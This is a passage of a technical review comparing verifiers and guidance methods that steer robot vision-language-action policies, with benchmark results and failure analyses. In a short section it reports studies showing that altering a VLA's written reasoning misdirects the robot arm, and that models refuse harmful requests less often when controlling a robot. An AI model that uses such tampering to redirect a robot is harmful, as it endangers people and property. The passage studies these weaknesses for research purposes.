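The verifier can select a good motion only if the policy produces one. With the LIBERO-100 data, SEAL raised success from 30% to 82% at putting the cream cheese and tomato sauce in the basket, but only from 0% to 4% with the milk and butter. The same limit explains why each additional sample helps less. Going from one sample to ten raised success on new combinations by 15 points, and most of that gain came from the first few.

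SEAL also helped when the test conditions changed. Success rose from 86% to 95% with reworded instructions, from 81% to 91% with different names for the objects, and from 91% to 98% with different surrounding objects. With a new background and camera angle, it rose from 25% to 46%. But SEAL could not always make up for the damage done by training the model to reason. With the new camera angle, ordinary π0 put the bowl in the drawer and closed it in 72% of trials, the reasoning VLA in 2% and SEAL in 32%.

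### Prediction without errors

All these results depend on a perfect predictor. Once the VLM approves a sequence, SEAL sets all ten simulators to the state in which that sequence ended, so the robot never has to repeat the motion in a world that might respond differently. A real robot would still have to perform the approved motion, and the soup could slip even if it hadn't in simulation.

Wu, Li and colleagues suggest using a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of the real scene instead. A world model's images would have to be accurate enough for the policy to continue each sequence and for the VLM to judge the result. The researchers did not test SEAL with an imperfect predictor, with a weaker VLM or on a real robot.

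There is some evidence that learned predictions can be good enough for a simpler version of this problem. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) used a learned world model to choose among eight candidate actions from π0 on 16 simulated tasks. This raised success from 65% to 77%. On seven tasks with room for improvement, the world model achieved 82% of the gain from using the simulator itself. Choosing with an untrained predictor did worse than no selection.

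Their world model predicted only five control steps ahead, and the robot took new images after each one. The judge was a measure of distance to an image from an expert's run of the same episode, not a VLM. SEAL has to predict a complete plan step without new images, and it has no expert image to show what the result should look like.

Speed is another difficulty. SEAL averaged 347 milliseconds per action step with ten samples and 147 with one, but each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds. The average is low because a plan step contains many actions and the queries run in the background. A real arm would have to wait at the start of every plan step until the VLM approved a sequence. The reported time also includes only sampling and verification, with no separate entry for predicting outcomes.

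### When the plan is wrong

SEAL's VLM receives the current plan step but not the user's full instruction, so it cannot detect when the plan names the wrong object. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of such errors in a policy without a verifier, DeepThinkVLA, which writes a few sentences of reasoning before every ten actions. They replaced object names in its instruction, its reasoning or both, and ran 600 episodes per condition on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene and only the language determines the goal.

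| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Generated from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning recovered more than half of the success lost to a wrong instruction, so a person who can edit the reasoning text can partly correct the robot. Anyone with the same access can also misdirect it. In two failures the researchers inspected, the arm reached for the object named in the altered reasoning.

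In the second row, which matters most for SEAL, the robot still did what the user asked in about three quarters of the episodes, despite the wrong text. A verifier that compared those motions with the text would reject them and approve any that took the wrong object. Enforcing the plan would therefore remove the protection that a robot gets from sometimes ignoring it. Trinh and colleagues did not test this combination, but the outcome follows from what SEAL's VLM is asked to judge.

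How often this would matter depends on how often plans are wrong. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) also studied DeepThinkVLA in *When Reasoning Helps Action*. About 31% of the model's claims about what the gripper held were wrong, as were about 31% of its claims about what to do next. They trained a second model, built on a VLM but with a number as its output instead of text, to predict whether unfinished reasoning would turn out correct, and used it to steer DeepThinkVLA's choice of words. This cut both error rates to between 10% and 14%, but success on LIBERO-Plus hardly changed.

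This fits Trinh and colleagues' finding that altering the reasoning lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points on the other three LIBERO suites, where more of the task can be inferred from the scene. If a policy's plan has little effect on its actions, correcting the text won't help unless something also makes the motion follow the corrected plan, which is a point in SEAL's favour. In driving, where the policy responded more strongly to its reasoning, the same kind of correction reduced collisions by 30.4% on a set of difficult simulated scenes.

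Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, tested both remedies together. Their system, CoRAct, trains a VLA to match its motions to its written movements and target points, so it needs no verifier at run time. On a simulated task of inserting a flower, the robot had to recover from its own mistakes, which often led it to write bad plans. Better matching alone raised success only from 24% to 26%. Having GPT-5.6 Sol correct the plans instead raised it to 52%, and doing both raised it to 66%, so better matching helped much more when the plans were corrected.

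CoRAct's real-robot results also support training a policy to follow its plan, though they are not evidence for SEAL's run-time check. In 30 trials on each of three tasks, CoRAct succeeded 57%, 47% and 63% of the time, compared with 40%, 33% and 57% for the best other system on each task. The systems also differ in other ways, so a closer match between motion and plan may account for only part of the gain.

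Another option is to have the VLA act first and explain afterwards, so that the plan doesn't influence the action. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that this worked better than reasoning first in both driving and manipulation. But it leaves a verifier with no plan to check the action against beforehand. *τ0-VLA* (2026) keeps the plan and checks it too, comparing several possible written steps by the final image a world model predicts for each.

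A plan can also be wrong because it misdescribes the scene. Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to check five links in the reasoning of driving models, from the camera image to the planned path. For their initial model, the path matched the stated decision in 60% of cases, but the scene description matched the image in only 48%. SEAL checks whether the robot's actions match its written plan, which is similar to comparing the path with the decision, but it assumes the scene description behind the plan is correct.

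An action can match the plan and still be unsafe. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that seven leading models refused 73% of harmful requests in text but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. These models did not use SEAL, but if a harmful request led to a clear plan and the motion carried it out, SEAL's verifier would approve the motion if it answered its prompt correctly. A motion that knocked over a glass on the way could also pass, because the verifier checks whether the target object is in the gripper or at its destination.

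## Guiding action generation with reward code written by a VLM (VLS)

In Vision-Language Steering (VLS), Liu and colleagues have the VLM write code that describes a good motion, and use that code to guide action generation. FOREWARN, UPS and SEAL instead judge finished candidates.

VLS is meant for robots that have the right skill but face a changed scene. For example, a policy that can put a cup in the middle of a table may miss when the cup has to go near the edge. Choosing among candidate actions won't help if they all aim at the middle, but guiding the policy while it generates an action might redirect the same motion.

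### From a scene to a scoring function

The VLM first names the objects that matter for the task. A segmentation model outlines them in the camera image, and depth measurements convert the outlined pixels into points in space. VLS then groups points that lie close together and look alike into a small set of three-dimensional keypoints. A drawer might get a keypoint on its handle.

Next, the VLM divides the task into stages, such as reaching for an orange and carrying it to a plate, and writes a reward function for each stage as a short program. A simple (invented) reward for the reaching stage is

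R(a) = −(1/T) · Σ ‖x_t − p‖

where x_t is the gripper's position after action t of the chunk a, T is the number of actions, and p is the keypoint on the orange. This is the formula that ITPS uses for a click, with a minus sign because VLS looks for high scores. The difference is that p now comes from the VLM and the cameras, not from a person who knows which object they want.

The reward must be differentiable, meaning that a small change in the actions produces a small, computable change in the score. A distance has this property, but a yes-or-no test of whether the gripper has touched the orange does not, so it would give the generator no direction to move in. The gradient is computed through the written code rather than through the VLM, so the robot does not have to query the VLM at each denoising step.

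### Steering a batch of candidates

For a diffusion policy, VLS changes the noise estimate ε at noise level k to

ε̂ = ε(a_k, o, ℓ, k) − λ · √(1 − ᾱ_k) · g,  with g = ∇R(a_k)

Here a_k is the partly noisy chunk, o and ℓ are the observation and instruction, λ is the guidance strength, and √(1 − ᾱ_k) is the standard deviation of the noise at that level. The sampler subtracts the noise estimate from the chunk, so subtracting g from the estimate pushes the chunk towards a higher reward. With the example reward, this moves every position on the path straight towards the orange. For a flow-matching policy, VLS adds λ · g to the velocity. VLS also repeats steps, as ITPS does, to sample more accurately, with four repetitions for diffusion policies.

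The equation applies the reward to the noisy chunk. Song, Le and colleagues (2026), who present a related system in *OmniGuide*, argue that this cannot work well because constraints apply to the path the robot finally takes. Their program first estimates the finished chunk from the noisy one, then scores that estimate.

VLS generates a batch of candidates together and pushes them apart early on, so that they don't all settle on the same behaviour. It then periodically replaces weak candidates with copies of strong ones. Each place in the new batch goes to candidate i with probability

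w_i = exp(R_i) / Σ exp(R_j)

The scale of the reward determines how strongly this selection favours candidates with higher rewards. Suppose one candidate stays 5 cm from the orange on average and another 20 cm. If the code measures distance in metres, the rewards are −0.05 and −0.20, and the two candidates get 54% and 46% of the places. In centimetres, the rewards are −5 and −20, and the first candidate gets practically all the places.

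The guidance is supposed to weaken as the robot gets closer to satisfying the stage's reward, which leaves fine work such as closing the gripper to the policy. For each new chunk, VLS compares the latest reward R_t with the reward R_first of the first chunk in the stage:

λ_t = λ_max · sigmoid(1 − R_t / R_first)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The strength starts at half of λ_max and falls as R_t grows, but only if the rewards are positive. With the negative distance above as the reward, an improvement from −0.20 to −0.05 would raise the strength from 50% to 68% of the maximum. With a positive reward such as exp(−10d), where d is the average distance in metres, the same improvement would lower it from 50% to 3%. Two programs that rank every motion in the same order can therefore make the arm behave quite differently.

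VLS treats a stage as complete when the score is above an upper threshold and reinforces the current stage when the score is below a lower one. It carries on as before when the score is in between. A single threshold could make the robot switch back and forth whenever the score hovered around it. At a switch, the VLM checks the outcome and either moves on to the next reward function or keeps the current one, for instance because an object slipped.

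### Results in simulation and on a real arm

CALVIN is a simulated benchmark in which an arm works at a table with a drawer, a door, a switch, a button and three coloured cubes. VLS succeeded in 94% of episodes with the cubes and 87% with the other objects. These rates are 7.4 and 9.6 times those of the unsteered diffusion policy, which implies that the unsteered policy succeeded in about 13% and 9%. The project page lists eleven tasks, so a policy that picked one at random would do about as well as the unsteered one. CALVIN therefore seems to test mainly whether VLS can select the right skill, which VLS does very well.

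On LIBERO-PRO, a harder benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested the two changes that had hurt VLAs most, which were instructions for a different task and objects in new positions. They steered a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO and ran 200 episodes for each figure in the table.

| Suite | New task, unsteered | New task, VLS | Moved objects, unsteered | Moved objects, VLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 12% | 33.5% | 29% | 38% |
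| Spatial | 48.5% | 54% | 41% | 42% |
| Object | 10.5% | 41% | 16% | 45% |
| Long | 21.5% | 25.5% | 11% | 15.5% |

The overall average rose from 23.7% to 36.8%, and more than half of the gain came from the Object suite. VLS added only two successes in 200 episodes in the Spatial suite with moved objects. A keypoint on the right object evidently helps when the robot would otherwise reach for the wrong one, but it helps much less with long tasks.

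A real Franka arm had to put an orange or a banana on the plate that the instruction named. VLS averaged 69% on these familiar tasks, 19 points more than unsteered π0.5. When Liu and colleagues replaced the banana with a mug that the policy had never seen, π0.5 scored 0% without steering and 40% with VLS. These scores give half credit for grasping the correct object, so 40% over 20 trials could mean eight completed placements or sixteen grasps with no placement. The 0% means that π0.5 never picked up the mug without steering.

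### Gradients alone are not enough

Liu and colleagues removed the parts of VLS one at a time. Success fell almost to zero without the reward gradient. Removing the copying step or the early push for variety reduced success less, and they conclude that the gradient is the main reason VLS works.

Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues (2026) later reran the released VLS code on the same two LIBERO-PRO changes in *VG-Steer*, and their results complicate this. The full system averaged 29.8%, unsteered π0.5 averaged 26.3%, and a version with gradients but only one candidate, and so no copying, averaged 19.4%. The comparison isn't exact, because the gradient-only version also used 10 denoising steps instead of 50, and the VLS runs appear to have used a different π0.5 checkpoint from the unsteered ones.

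Both results can be right. If the policy rarely aims at the target, copying the best of a bad batch achieves little, so the gradient is essential. But the gradient will also spoil some chunks, and a single candidate leaves no alternative when that happens. Using a batch slows generation, however. In the rerun, full VLS took about 20 times as long as the unsteered policy to generate a chunk. Liu and colleagues also list this delay as a limitation.

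Bucker and colleagues also note that the released LIBERO code takes the objects' outlines and labels from the simulator. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether the system can find the right object, which is one of the most likely sources of error on a real robot.

### How an error in the score moves the arm

If a depth error places the keypoint for an orange 3 cm too low, inside the table, every guided step pulls the gripper towards the tabletop. The policy's estimate pulls back towards motions like those in the demonstrations, and λ determines which pull is stronger.

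A term missing from the reward can do as much harm as a wrong keypoint. The example reward has no term for a glass between the gripper and the orange, and it is highest when the gripper goes straight to the target. If the policy has learned to go round the glass, the gradient pushes the path back towards the glass. Best-of-N selection with the same reward would also pick the straightest candidate, but only from those the policy had produced.

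The other safeguards in VLS rely on the same reward. The reward rises as the gripper approaches a wrong keypoint, so the program copies the candidates that go there and may mark the stage complete. The only check that doesn't rely on the reward is when the VLM looks at the outcome as the stage switches, after the arm has moved.

Attarian, Vyse and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurement of how guidance magnifies a verifier's errors in *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers*. Their verifiers are small networks, not VLMs, trained on a policy's own successful and failed runs. They used the same verifiers both to select among ten candidates and to guide generation by gradient. In some experiments, they deliberately paired a policy with a verifier trained on another policy's runs. In the table, "Transport" is a simulated task in which one robot arm hands a hammer to another.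 Policy A learned from people of mixed skill, and policy B from proficient ones.

| Policy and source of the verifier's data | No steering | Best-of-N | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on 11 LIBERO tasks, own runs | 25.5% | 56.3% | 75.3% |
| Transport, policy A, own runs | 56.6% | 62.7% | 64.7% |
| Transport, policy A, runs of B | 56.6% | 54.3% | 13.6% |
| Transport, policy B, runs of A | 81.1% | 79.4% | 27.9% |

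With a verifier that suits the policy, guidance does at least as well as selection here, and far better on LIBERO. With a mismatched verifier, selection lowers the score by about two points and guidance lowers it by more than 40. The Transport rows use a classifier that predicts success or failure. A mismatched verifier that estimates the time left until success caused a smaller drop, as did the mismatched classifier on a second task. But the last two columns use the same verifier, so the larger drop under guidance comes from using the verifier's gradient to shape the motion.

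Attarian and colleagues also warn that adjusting guidance strength on a real robot is a safety risk because high values can lead to extreme actions, so they advise starting with a low value. They used only best-of-N in their trials on a real two-armed robot, for simplicity. Success rose by 25 to 80 percentage points on five tasks.

Choosing a low starting value for the guidance strength, λ, is harder with VLS, because the VLM writes new reward functions for each task. A reward in centimetres has a gradient 100 times as large as the same reward in metres, so a value of λ that moves the arm slightly in one stage could push it off course in the next. OmniGuide limits this effect by clipping the gradient at a maximum size. Even with fixed verifiers, the best strengths that Attarian and colleagues found for their simulated camera-based tasks ranged from 0.05 to 0.8.

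### Collisions

Liu and colleagues measured success and episode length, but not collisions. They open their paper by asking why policies fail near obstacles, yet their results don't show whether steering the arm reduces or increases collisions.

OmniGuide provides some of the missing evidence. Its VLM only points to the target in the image, rather than writing rewards, and a fixed formula attracts the gripper to that point. Obstacles come from a three-dimensional map of the scene, and each repels the robot with a force inversely proportional to the distance to its surface. An obstacle can therefore push the arm away even if the VLM doesn't identify it.

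Song and colleagues tested the repelling force on a simulated kitchen task in which the robot turns the spout of a sink. They varied the number of chosen points on the robot where the force acts, and separately recorded whether the robot's body touched the furniture.

| Points that obstacles repel | Success | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 8% |
| Gripper only | 84% | 14% |
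| Two points | 72% | 48% |
| Five points | 66% | 62% |

Without guidance, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 episodes but avoided collisions in only four, so at least 34 of the successes involved a collision. The gripper-only version collided in 86% of episodes, yet a benchmark that recorded only success would rate it best. This matters for VLS because a reward that scores only the gripper's path, like the example above, doesn't limit where the elbow goes.

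More guidance made the robot safer up to a point, but too much made it fail at the task. When Song and colleagues added noise to the depth measurements, success fell from 72% to 48% while collision-free episodes rose from 48% to 74%, because the noise made obstacles appear larger. Random errors in the target's position lowered success on another task from 64% to 44%. A more worrying error could occur when the program prepares the obstacle map. It deletes whatever appears to match the words of the instruction so that the robot can approach its target. If it mistook a glass for the target, the glass would no longer repel the arm.

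Song and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of guidance offers no guarantee. *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?* (2025) lists the same weakness for guidance in general, along with the need to tune its strength. *CAPE* (2025), a paper on collision avoidance, explains that tuning is difficult because weak guidance fails to prevent collisions and overly strong guidance pushes the motion away from anything the policy has learned.

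How the program distributes the push along the motion may matter as much as its strength. *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026) compares two methods, neither using a VLM, on real robots. One corrects each position separately when it comes too close to an obstacle. The other works with policies whose actions are small movements. It adjusts all the movements that led to the dangerous position, so the arm makes a complete detour. The first method finished the task without a collision in 8 of 140 trials and the second in 105.

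### Following a successful run instead of a written reward

VG-Steer replaces most of the written reward with a recording of the robot succeeding at a similar task, chosen by the similarity of the images and instructions. A VLM selects which distances and angles matter in each phase, and the recording supplies their values. For putting a can of soup in a basket, GPT-5.4 chose the distance from each finger to the can, the direction the gripper was pointing and, later, the can's position relative to the basket.

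The program then steers the policy so that these quantities change over time as they did in the recording. It minimises

L(A) = ½ · Σ w_n · (d_n,t(A) − d*_n,t)²

where d_n,t(A) is the value of quantity n that chunk A would produce at step t, d* is its value in the recording, w_n is a weight, and the sum runs over all quantities and steps. A reward that says only "get close to the can" ignores how the gripper should approach it. The recording includes the speed and the angle of an approach that worked.

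VG-Steer also sets guidance strength more cautiously. It keeps only the gradient's direction and searches at each denoising step for the step size that lowers L most. If no step size lowers L, it leaves the policy's motion unchanged. Bucker and colleagues call this a "do-no-harm" guard, but the only harm it detects is a higher L. If the program measures distances to the wrong object, the guard will let the arm approach that object. VG-Steer also still uses code written by the VLM for the tests that end each phase, such as whether both fingertips are within 8 cm of the can.

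Whether the method helped or hurt depended on adjusting the step size. On the two LIBERO-PRO changes, taking a fixed step along the raw gradient lowered π0.5's success rate from 26.3% to 23.8%. Searching for a step size raised it to 35.0%, and keeping only the gradient's direction brought it to 37.5%, compared with 29.8% for the rerun of VLS. With steering, generating a chunk took only 1.2 times as long, but preparing for an episode on the real robot took about 30 seconds.

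These gains depended on perfect perception and on a policy that performed poorly without steering. The table also includes two milder changes, which π0.5 handles well without steering, and a version of VG-Steer that uses a VLM and a segmentation model to find the objects.

| Change | Unsteered π0.5 | VG-Steer, simulator's labels | VG-Steer, real perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task | 26.3% | 40.8% | 24.8% |
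| Moved objects | 26.3% | 34.3% | 24.5% |
| Different-looking objects | 83.0% | 65.8% | 47.5% |
| Reworded instruction | 92.3% | 75.0% | 55.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 53.9% | 38.0% |

With real perception, steering made the robot perform worse under every kind of change. Even with perfect labels, it caused many episodes to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. A robot that faces all four kinds of change would do better without steering than with constant steering. To benefit from steering, it would need a way to detect when the policy can't handle a situation on its own.

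The full system did help on a real arm in a simpler scene. Bucker and colleagues used a policy trained only to put cables in a bag, and gave VG-Steer a recording of one successful run. When a cable, a banana and a spoon lay on the table and the instruction named one of them, the unsteered arm grasped the wrong object in 11 of 24 trials and the steered arm in one. Completed tasks rose from 8 to 15. When they moved the cable moderately outside the area covered in training, successes rose from 8 to 17 of 27. When they moved it further, both versions failed in all 12 trials, which suggests that guidance can extend a skill slightly but cannot supply one the policy lacks.

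Steering also changed how the robot failed. The unsteered arm mostly missed the cable or took the wrong object. The steered arm made these mistakes less often, and more of its remaining failures came from dropping objects on the way to the bag. Dropping a cable is harmless, but an arm that picks up more objects has more chances to drop them.

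## Scoring short action sequences in real time (RoboMonkey and its successors)

A steered robot cannot make its next move until the verifier has chosen one. If a policy outputs chunks of eight actions and the arm carries out 15 actions a second, each chunk lasts about half a second. FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds to choose, so the arm would stand still nearly 90% of the time. Longer chunks would reduce the share of time spent waiting, but the robot would then move for longer without checking whether the scene has changed.

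Most of FOREWARN's delay comes from generating text. Researchers have tried to avoid this delay by having a VLM-based model output a single number, or by querying the VLM only before the robot starts moving or when the policy seems to be failing.

### Ranking actions by their distance from a demonstration

In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) adapted LLaVA-7B, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, to score candidate actions in the control loop. They replaced the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a score. The modified model takes the camera image, the instruction and one candidate action, and scores the action in a single pass through the network, whereas writing a sentence takes roughly one pass per word.

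Training it required no human labels. The data came from Bridge V2, a collection of more than 40,000 recordings of a small robot arm called the WidowX. For each recorded situation, a policy proposed many actions, and the program merged similar ones and compared the rest in pairs. The winner a_W of each pair is the action closer to a*, the one the demonstrator took:

RMSE(a_W, a*) < RMSE(a_L, a*)

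RMSE, or root-mean-square error, measures the distance between two lists of numbers, and a_L is the losing action. Kwok and colleagues generated 20 million such comparisons. The verifier R learns from them by minimising the average of

−log σ( R(a_W) − R(a_L) − α · (Δ* − Δ̂)² )

where σ is the sigmoid function. Without the last term, this is the standard loss for learning from preferences, and it falls as the winner's score rises above the loser's. Δ* is the difference between the two actions' errors and Δ̂ the difference between their scores, so the last term penalises the verifier if, for example, it scores a good action and a terrible one almost equally. Setting α to 0.1 instead of 0 raised a combined measure of accuracy only from 0.83 to 0.85, so the plain comparison does most of the work.

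The base policy is OpenVLA, a VLA that outputs one action at a time as seven numbers, six for the gripper's movement and rotation and one for whether it is open. RoboMonkey samples five actions from OpenVLA and sets the gripper open or closed by majority vote. It then fits a Gaussian distribution to the other six numbers, draws 16 new candidates from it and executes the one with the highest score. Drawing from a Gaussian is much faster than sampling more actions from OpenVLA.

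The whole cycle takes about 650 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. OpenVLA alone needs about 150 milliseconds, so verification slows the arm from about seven actions a second to about one and a half. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too slow for tasks that need rapid control.

### Results against an earlier value function

RoboMonkey was compared with V-GPS, whose value function is not a VLM. The value function learns from recorded robot data to estimate how much future reward an action will lead to. In principle, future reward is a better target than resemblance to a demonstration, because it depends on the eventual outcome.

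In practice, V-GPS did worse than both RoboMonkey and unsteered OpenVLA. On a real WidowX arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions, RoboMonkey succeeded in 24 of 40 trials, unsteered OpenVLA in 14 and V-GPS in 12. On SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks designed to match real robot set-ups, RoboMonkey completed 47.5% of episodes, 9 percentage points more than OpenVLA, while V-GPS again did worse than OpenVLA without steering. RoboMonkey's simulated result is slightly inflated because Kwok and colleagues tried several sample counts on each task and reported the best result.

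After both the policy and the verifier were fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long, average success rose from 49.8% to 56.5%. The gain was 23 points on one of the ten tasks and zero on two others.

Another experiment measured error only as distance from the demonstrated action. A perfect verifier, which always picked the closest candidate, had lower error with more samples. But even the closest of just over 100 random actions beat OpenVLA's own choice, so this mainly shows how easy selection is when the verifier has access to the demonstrated action. RoboMonkey's trained verifier reduced the error by 21% when it chose among 64 samples from OpenVLA, and V-GPS reduced it by 6%. With three other policies, RoboMonkey reduced the error by 5% to 15%.

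One of the largest gains in simulation, 19 points, came on a task where OpenVLA often hit a wall while carrying an aubergine to a basket. Kwok and colleagues conclude that RoboMonkey reduces collisions, but they report success rates, which don't measure how often the arm hit something and still finished the task.

### Why closeness is not success

RoboMonkey's training rule prefers whichever of two actions is closer to the demonstrator's, which can teach the verifier to score a collision above a valid route. Suppose an arm has to go round a block, and the demonstrator moves 2 cm to the left in 60% of the recordings and 2 cm to the right in the other 40%. When the rule compares going right with going straight into the block, going straight wins in the 60% of cases where the demonstrator went left, because it is 2 cm from the demonstrated action and going right is 4 cm from it.

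Going left still gets the highest score, so no harm follows if it is among the candidates. But if the policy's samples all go right, which would be safe, the verifier favours whichever candidate bends furthest back towards the block. (The numbers are invented, but the ranking follows from the rule.)

Zhang and Shah (2026) raise a related objection in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*. They argue that RoboMonkey only refines small deviations around one behaviour, because it draws all its candidates from one Gaussian. They also argue that a verifier trained on actions like the policy's own reinforces the policy's biases. Their own test gives this argument little support. When they compared the two methods on single actions, RoboMonkey improved on the base policy in all four simulated tasks, while their system helped on some and hurt on others.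 They attribute this to the set-up, since their system is meant to judge whole chunks of actions.

The most direct remedy is to train the verifier on outcomes. The small verifier that Hsieh and colleagues tested against GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra learns from the policy's own successes and failures. The drawback is that the robot has to fail often enough to provide the data, whereas RoboMonkey can learn from existing demonstrations.

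### Does predicting the outcome earn its cost?

FOREWARN predicts each candidate's outcome, while RoboMonkey scores the action itself. In *Verify, Act, Distill*, Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026) compared these approaches in simulation under nearly equal conditions. Their verifier is a small network that takes features from a frozen VLM as input. They trained it with a rule like RoboMonkey's, ranking candidates by how close their first ten actions are to the recorded ones. At run time the robot samples eight action chunks and executes a weighted average of them, with larger weights for higher scores.

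One version of the verifier receives the current observation and the candidate actions. The other receives the latent state that a world model predicts will follow those ten actions. Both were trained on the same candidates for the same number of steps. The table gives success rates for an early and a later version of the base policy.

| Test | No steering | Actions scored directly | Predicted states scored |
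|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, early policy | 54.1% | 76.4% | 71.7% |
| LIBERO, later policy | 83.2% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus, later policy | 20.9% | 25.6% | 27.4% |

On familiar scenes, the prediction step lowered success by almost 5 points with the early policy and made no clear difference with the later one. It helped slightly on LIBERO-Plus, where conditions differ from training, but all of that gain came from the Object suite, where success rose from 24.9% to 32.5%. Hiratsuka and colleagues did not measure the delay on a robot, though running a world model for every candidate must add some.

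The comparison also provides evidence that success depends on more than closeness. With the later policy, the direct verifier agreed with the distance-based ranking in 73% of pairs and the predictive verifier in only 62%, yet the predictive verifier led to at least as many successes.

Scoring predicted states may be more useful for a different kind of verifier. Both versions here learned to judge how close the actions were to a recording, and the actions are the natural input for that. FOREWARN predicts outcomes so that a VLM can describe them and apply a new instruction, such as avoiding an oily handle. This experiment had no such instruction.

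Hiratsuka and colleagues also removed the run-time overhead by training the policy on the averaged chunks from successful steered episodes. Training on ten episodes per task raised the early policy's success rate without a verifier from 54.1% to 70.6%, about three quarters of the gain from steering. However, this training changes the policy, and its success rate fell on five of the 40 tasks. On LIBERO-Plus, steering produced no successful episodes to train on for 66 of 140 tasks.

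### Rewording the instruction beforehand

A VLA may fail at a task under one wording of the instruction and succeed under another. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to put a plastic container in a drawer that puts it in the oven instead. In the paper's system, CoVer, a VLM examines the first camera image and writes several rewordings of the instruction before the robot starts. The policy then samples candidate action chunks for each rewording, so the candidates differ more than samples from a single wording would.

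The model that scores these candidates is not a VLM that answers in text. It has 1 billion parameters and turns the image and instruction into a vector f, and the recent and proposed actions into a vector a. The score is the product of the two vectors, which is high when they point the same way. In training, the model receives a large batch of matching pairs and has to pick out which actions belong to which situation. For pair i the loss is

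−log [ exp(f_i · a_i) / Σ_j exp(f_i · a_j) ]

and a second term does the same with the roles of f and a exchanged. All the other actions in the batch serve as wrong answers, so nobody has to label failures.

This avoids ranking actions by their distance from one demonstration. However, every action in the training data comes from a demonstration, and most of the wrong answers come from other tasks or other moments. The model can learn that a motion belongs to the wrong task, but the data contains no examples of a motion that attempts the right task and then drops the container.

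While the robot runs, CoVer scores every candidate against the user's original instruction. It averages the scores of the candidates from each rewording, chooses the rewording with the highest average, and executes that rewording's best candidate. Using the original instruction matters because a rewording can be misleading. When Kwok, Zhang and colleagues used one random rewording and no verifier, the robot put the aubergine in the basket in 78% of episodes but put a drinks can on a plate in only 1%.

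CoVer was tested with deliberately difficult instructions. On four familiar SIMPLER tasks, π0 alone succeeded 41.5% of the time, and training it on reworded instructions raised this only to 44%. Using CoVer with the original π0 beat that retraining by 15 points on familiar tasks and 12 on unfamiliar ones. Combining CoVer with the retrained π0 worked best, with success rates of 65.5% on familiar tasks and 62.0% on unfamiliar ones. The paper's summary lists gains of 22 and 13 points over retraining as the effect of verification, but these appear to be the figures for the combined system.

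On a real arm, CoVer raised success by 30 percentage points on one task and 60 on another. The gain was smaller for π0.5 on three harder simulated tasks, where success rose from 3.8% to 13.1%, and nearly all of that increase came from one task.

The encoder processes the image and instruction while the policy generates its candidates, so scoring now adds only 8 milliseconds. Sampling and scoring 16 candidates took 453 milliseconds in total, and the policy took up almost all of that time, so a faster verifier would not help much. The success rates come from tests with 40 candidates, though, and the measured times suggest that these would take a little over a second.

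### Drawing a path once

VERITAS, the system that Zhang and Shah developed, also queries the VLM only at the start. The VLM names the object that matters, a detector locates it in the image, and the VLM then lists five to ten points in the image that the gripper should pass through. After that, verification is a matter of geometry. The program projects each candidate's gripper positions onto the image and computes

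score = −(distance from the nearest segment of the drawn path)

This alone would give full marks to a gripper that stopped on the path, so the program also checks that the gripper reaches the points in order.

The check takes less than a millisecond. With five samples from the policy, the arm keeps its normal rate of 15 actions a second. It executes eight actions before the policy samples again, so there are only about two decisions a second. RoboMonkey makes nearly as many decisions a second, but each covers only one action.

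In simulation, VERITAS raised success by an average of 12.6 points over four tasks. On real arms, it raised success by 35 points, averaged over two policies with two tasks each and 50 trials per task. Zhang and Shah also retrained the simulated policy on 656 of its successful steered runs, which raised its average success without steering by 9.7 points.

They also tried a version that tracks the objects and moves the points with them, but the fixed path did best in their simulated tests. When only the robot moves the objects on a table, looking at the scene just once may therefore reduce performance only slightly.

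The loss appears when something goes wrong. If the gripper drops a cup halfway to a shelf, the policy may respond to the new images with some candidates that go back for the cup. But the drawn path still leads to the shelf, so the verifier picks a candidate that continues with an empty gripper, where an unsteered policy might have recovered. Likewise, if a person reaches across the table and the policy produces a detour, the verifier scores the detour lower for leaving the path. Zhang and Shah acknowledge that a fixed path may not suit scenes that change quickly.

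A mistake in the path also stays until the task ends. The path is a line on a flat image and contains no depth, so a gripper that passes behind a glass can follow the same line as one that hits it. The score doesn't include grip force either.

Querying the VLM only once harms CoVer less. Its rewordings of the instruction stay fixed, but the scoring model receives a new image for every decision, so in principle it can give higher scores to actions that go back for the dropped cup. Whether it does depends on whether the demonstrations included dropped objects.

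### Querying the VLM again when the plan becomes erratic

*EVE* (Ali, Patlin and colleagues, 2025) returns to using a VLM during the task, but only when the policy's plans become inconsistent. At each step, the program compares the policy's new plans with its previous plans for the same moments. If the accumulated difference exceeds a threshold, the program queries two verifiers, both of which use the VLM Qwen-2.5-VL-72B without training it for the task.

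The Pivot verifier chooses among five of the policy's candidate paths, drawn on the camera image in different colours. The Primitive verifier chooses a corrective move, such as "nudge left" or "retreat", from a fixed list and doesn't receive the candidates. EVE takes a weighted average of the two answers and uses guidance to pull the policy's next chunk towards that average.

The table gives success rates on seven SIMPLER tasks with two robots, all with π0 as the base policy.

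| Method | WidowX | Google Robot | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 without steering | 72.2% | 60.2% | 67.1% |
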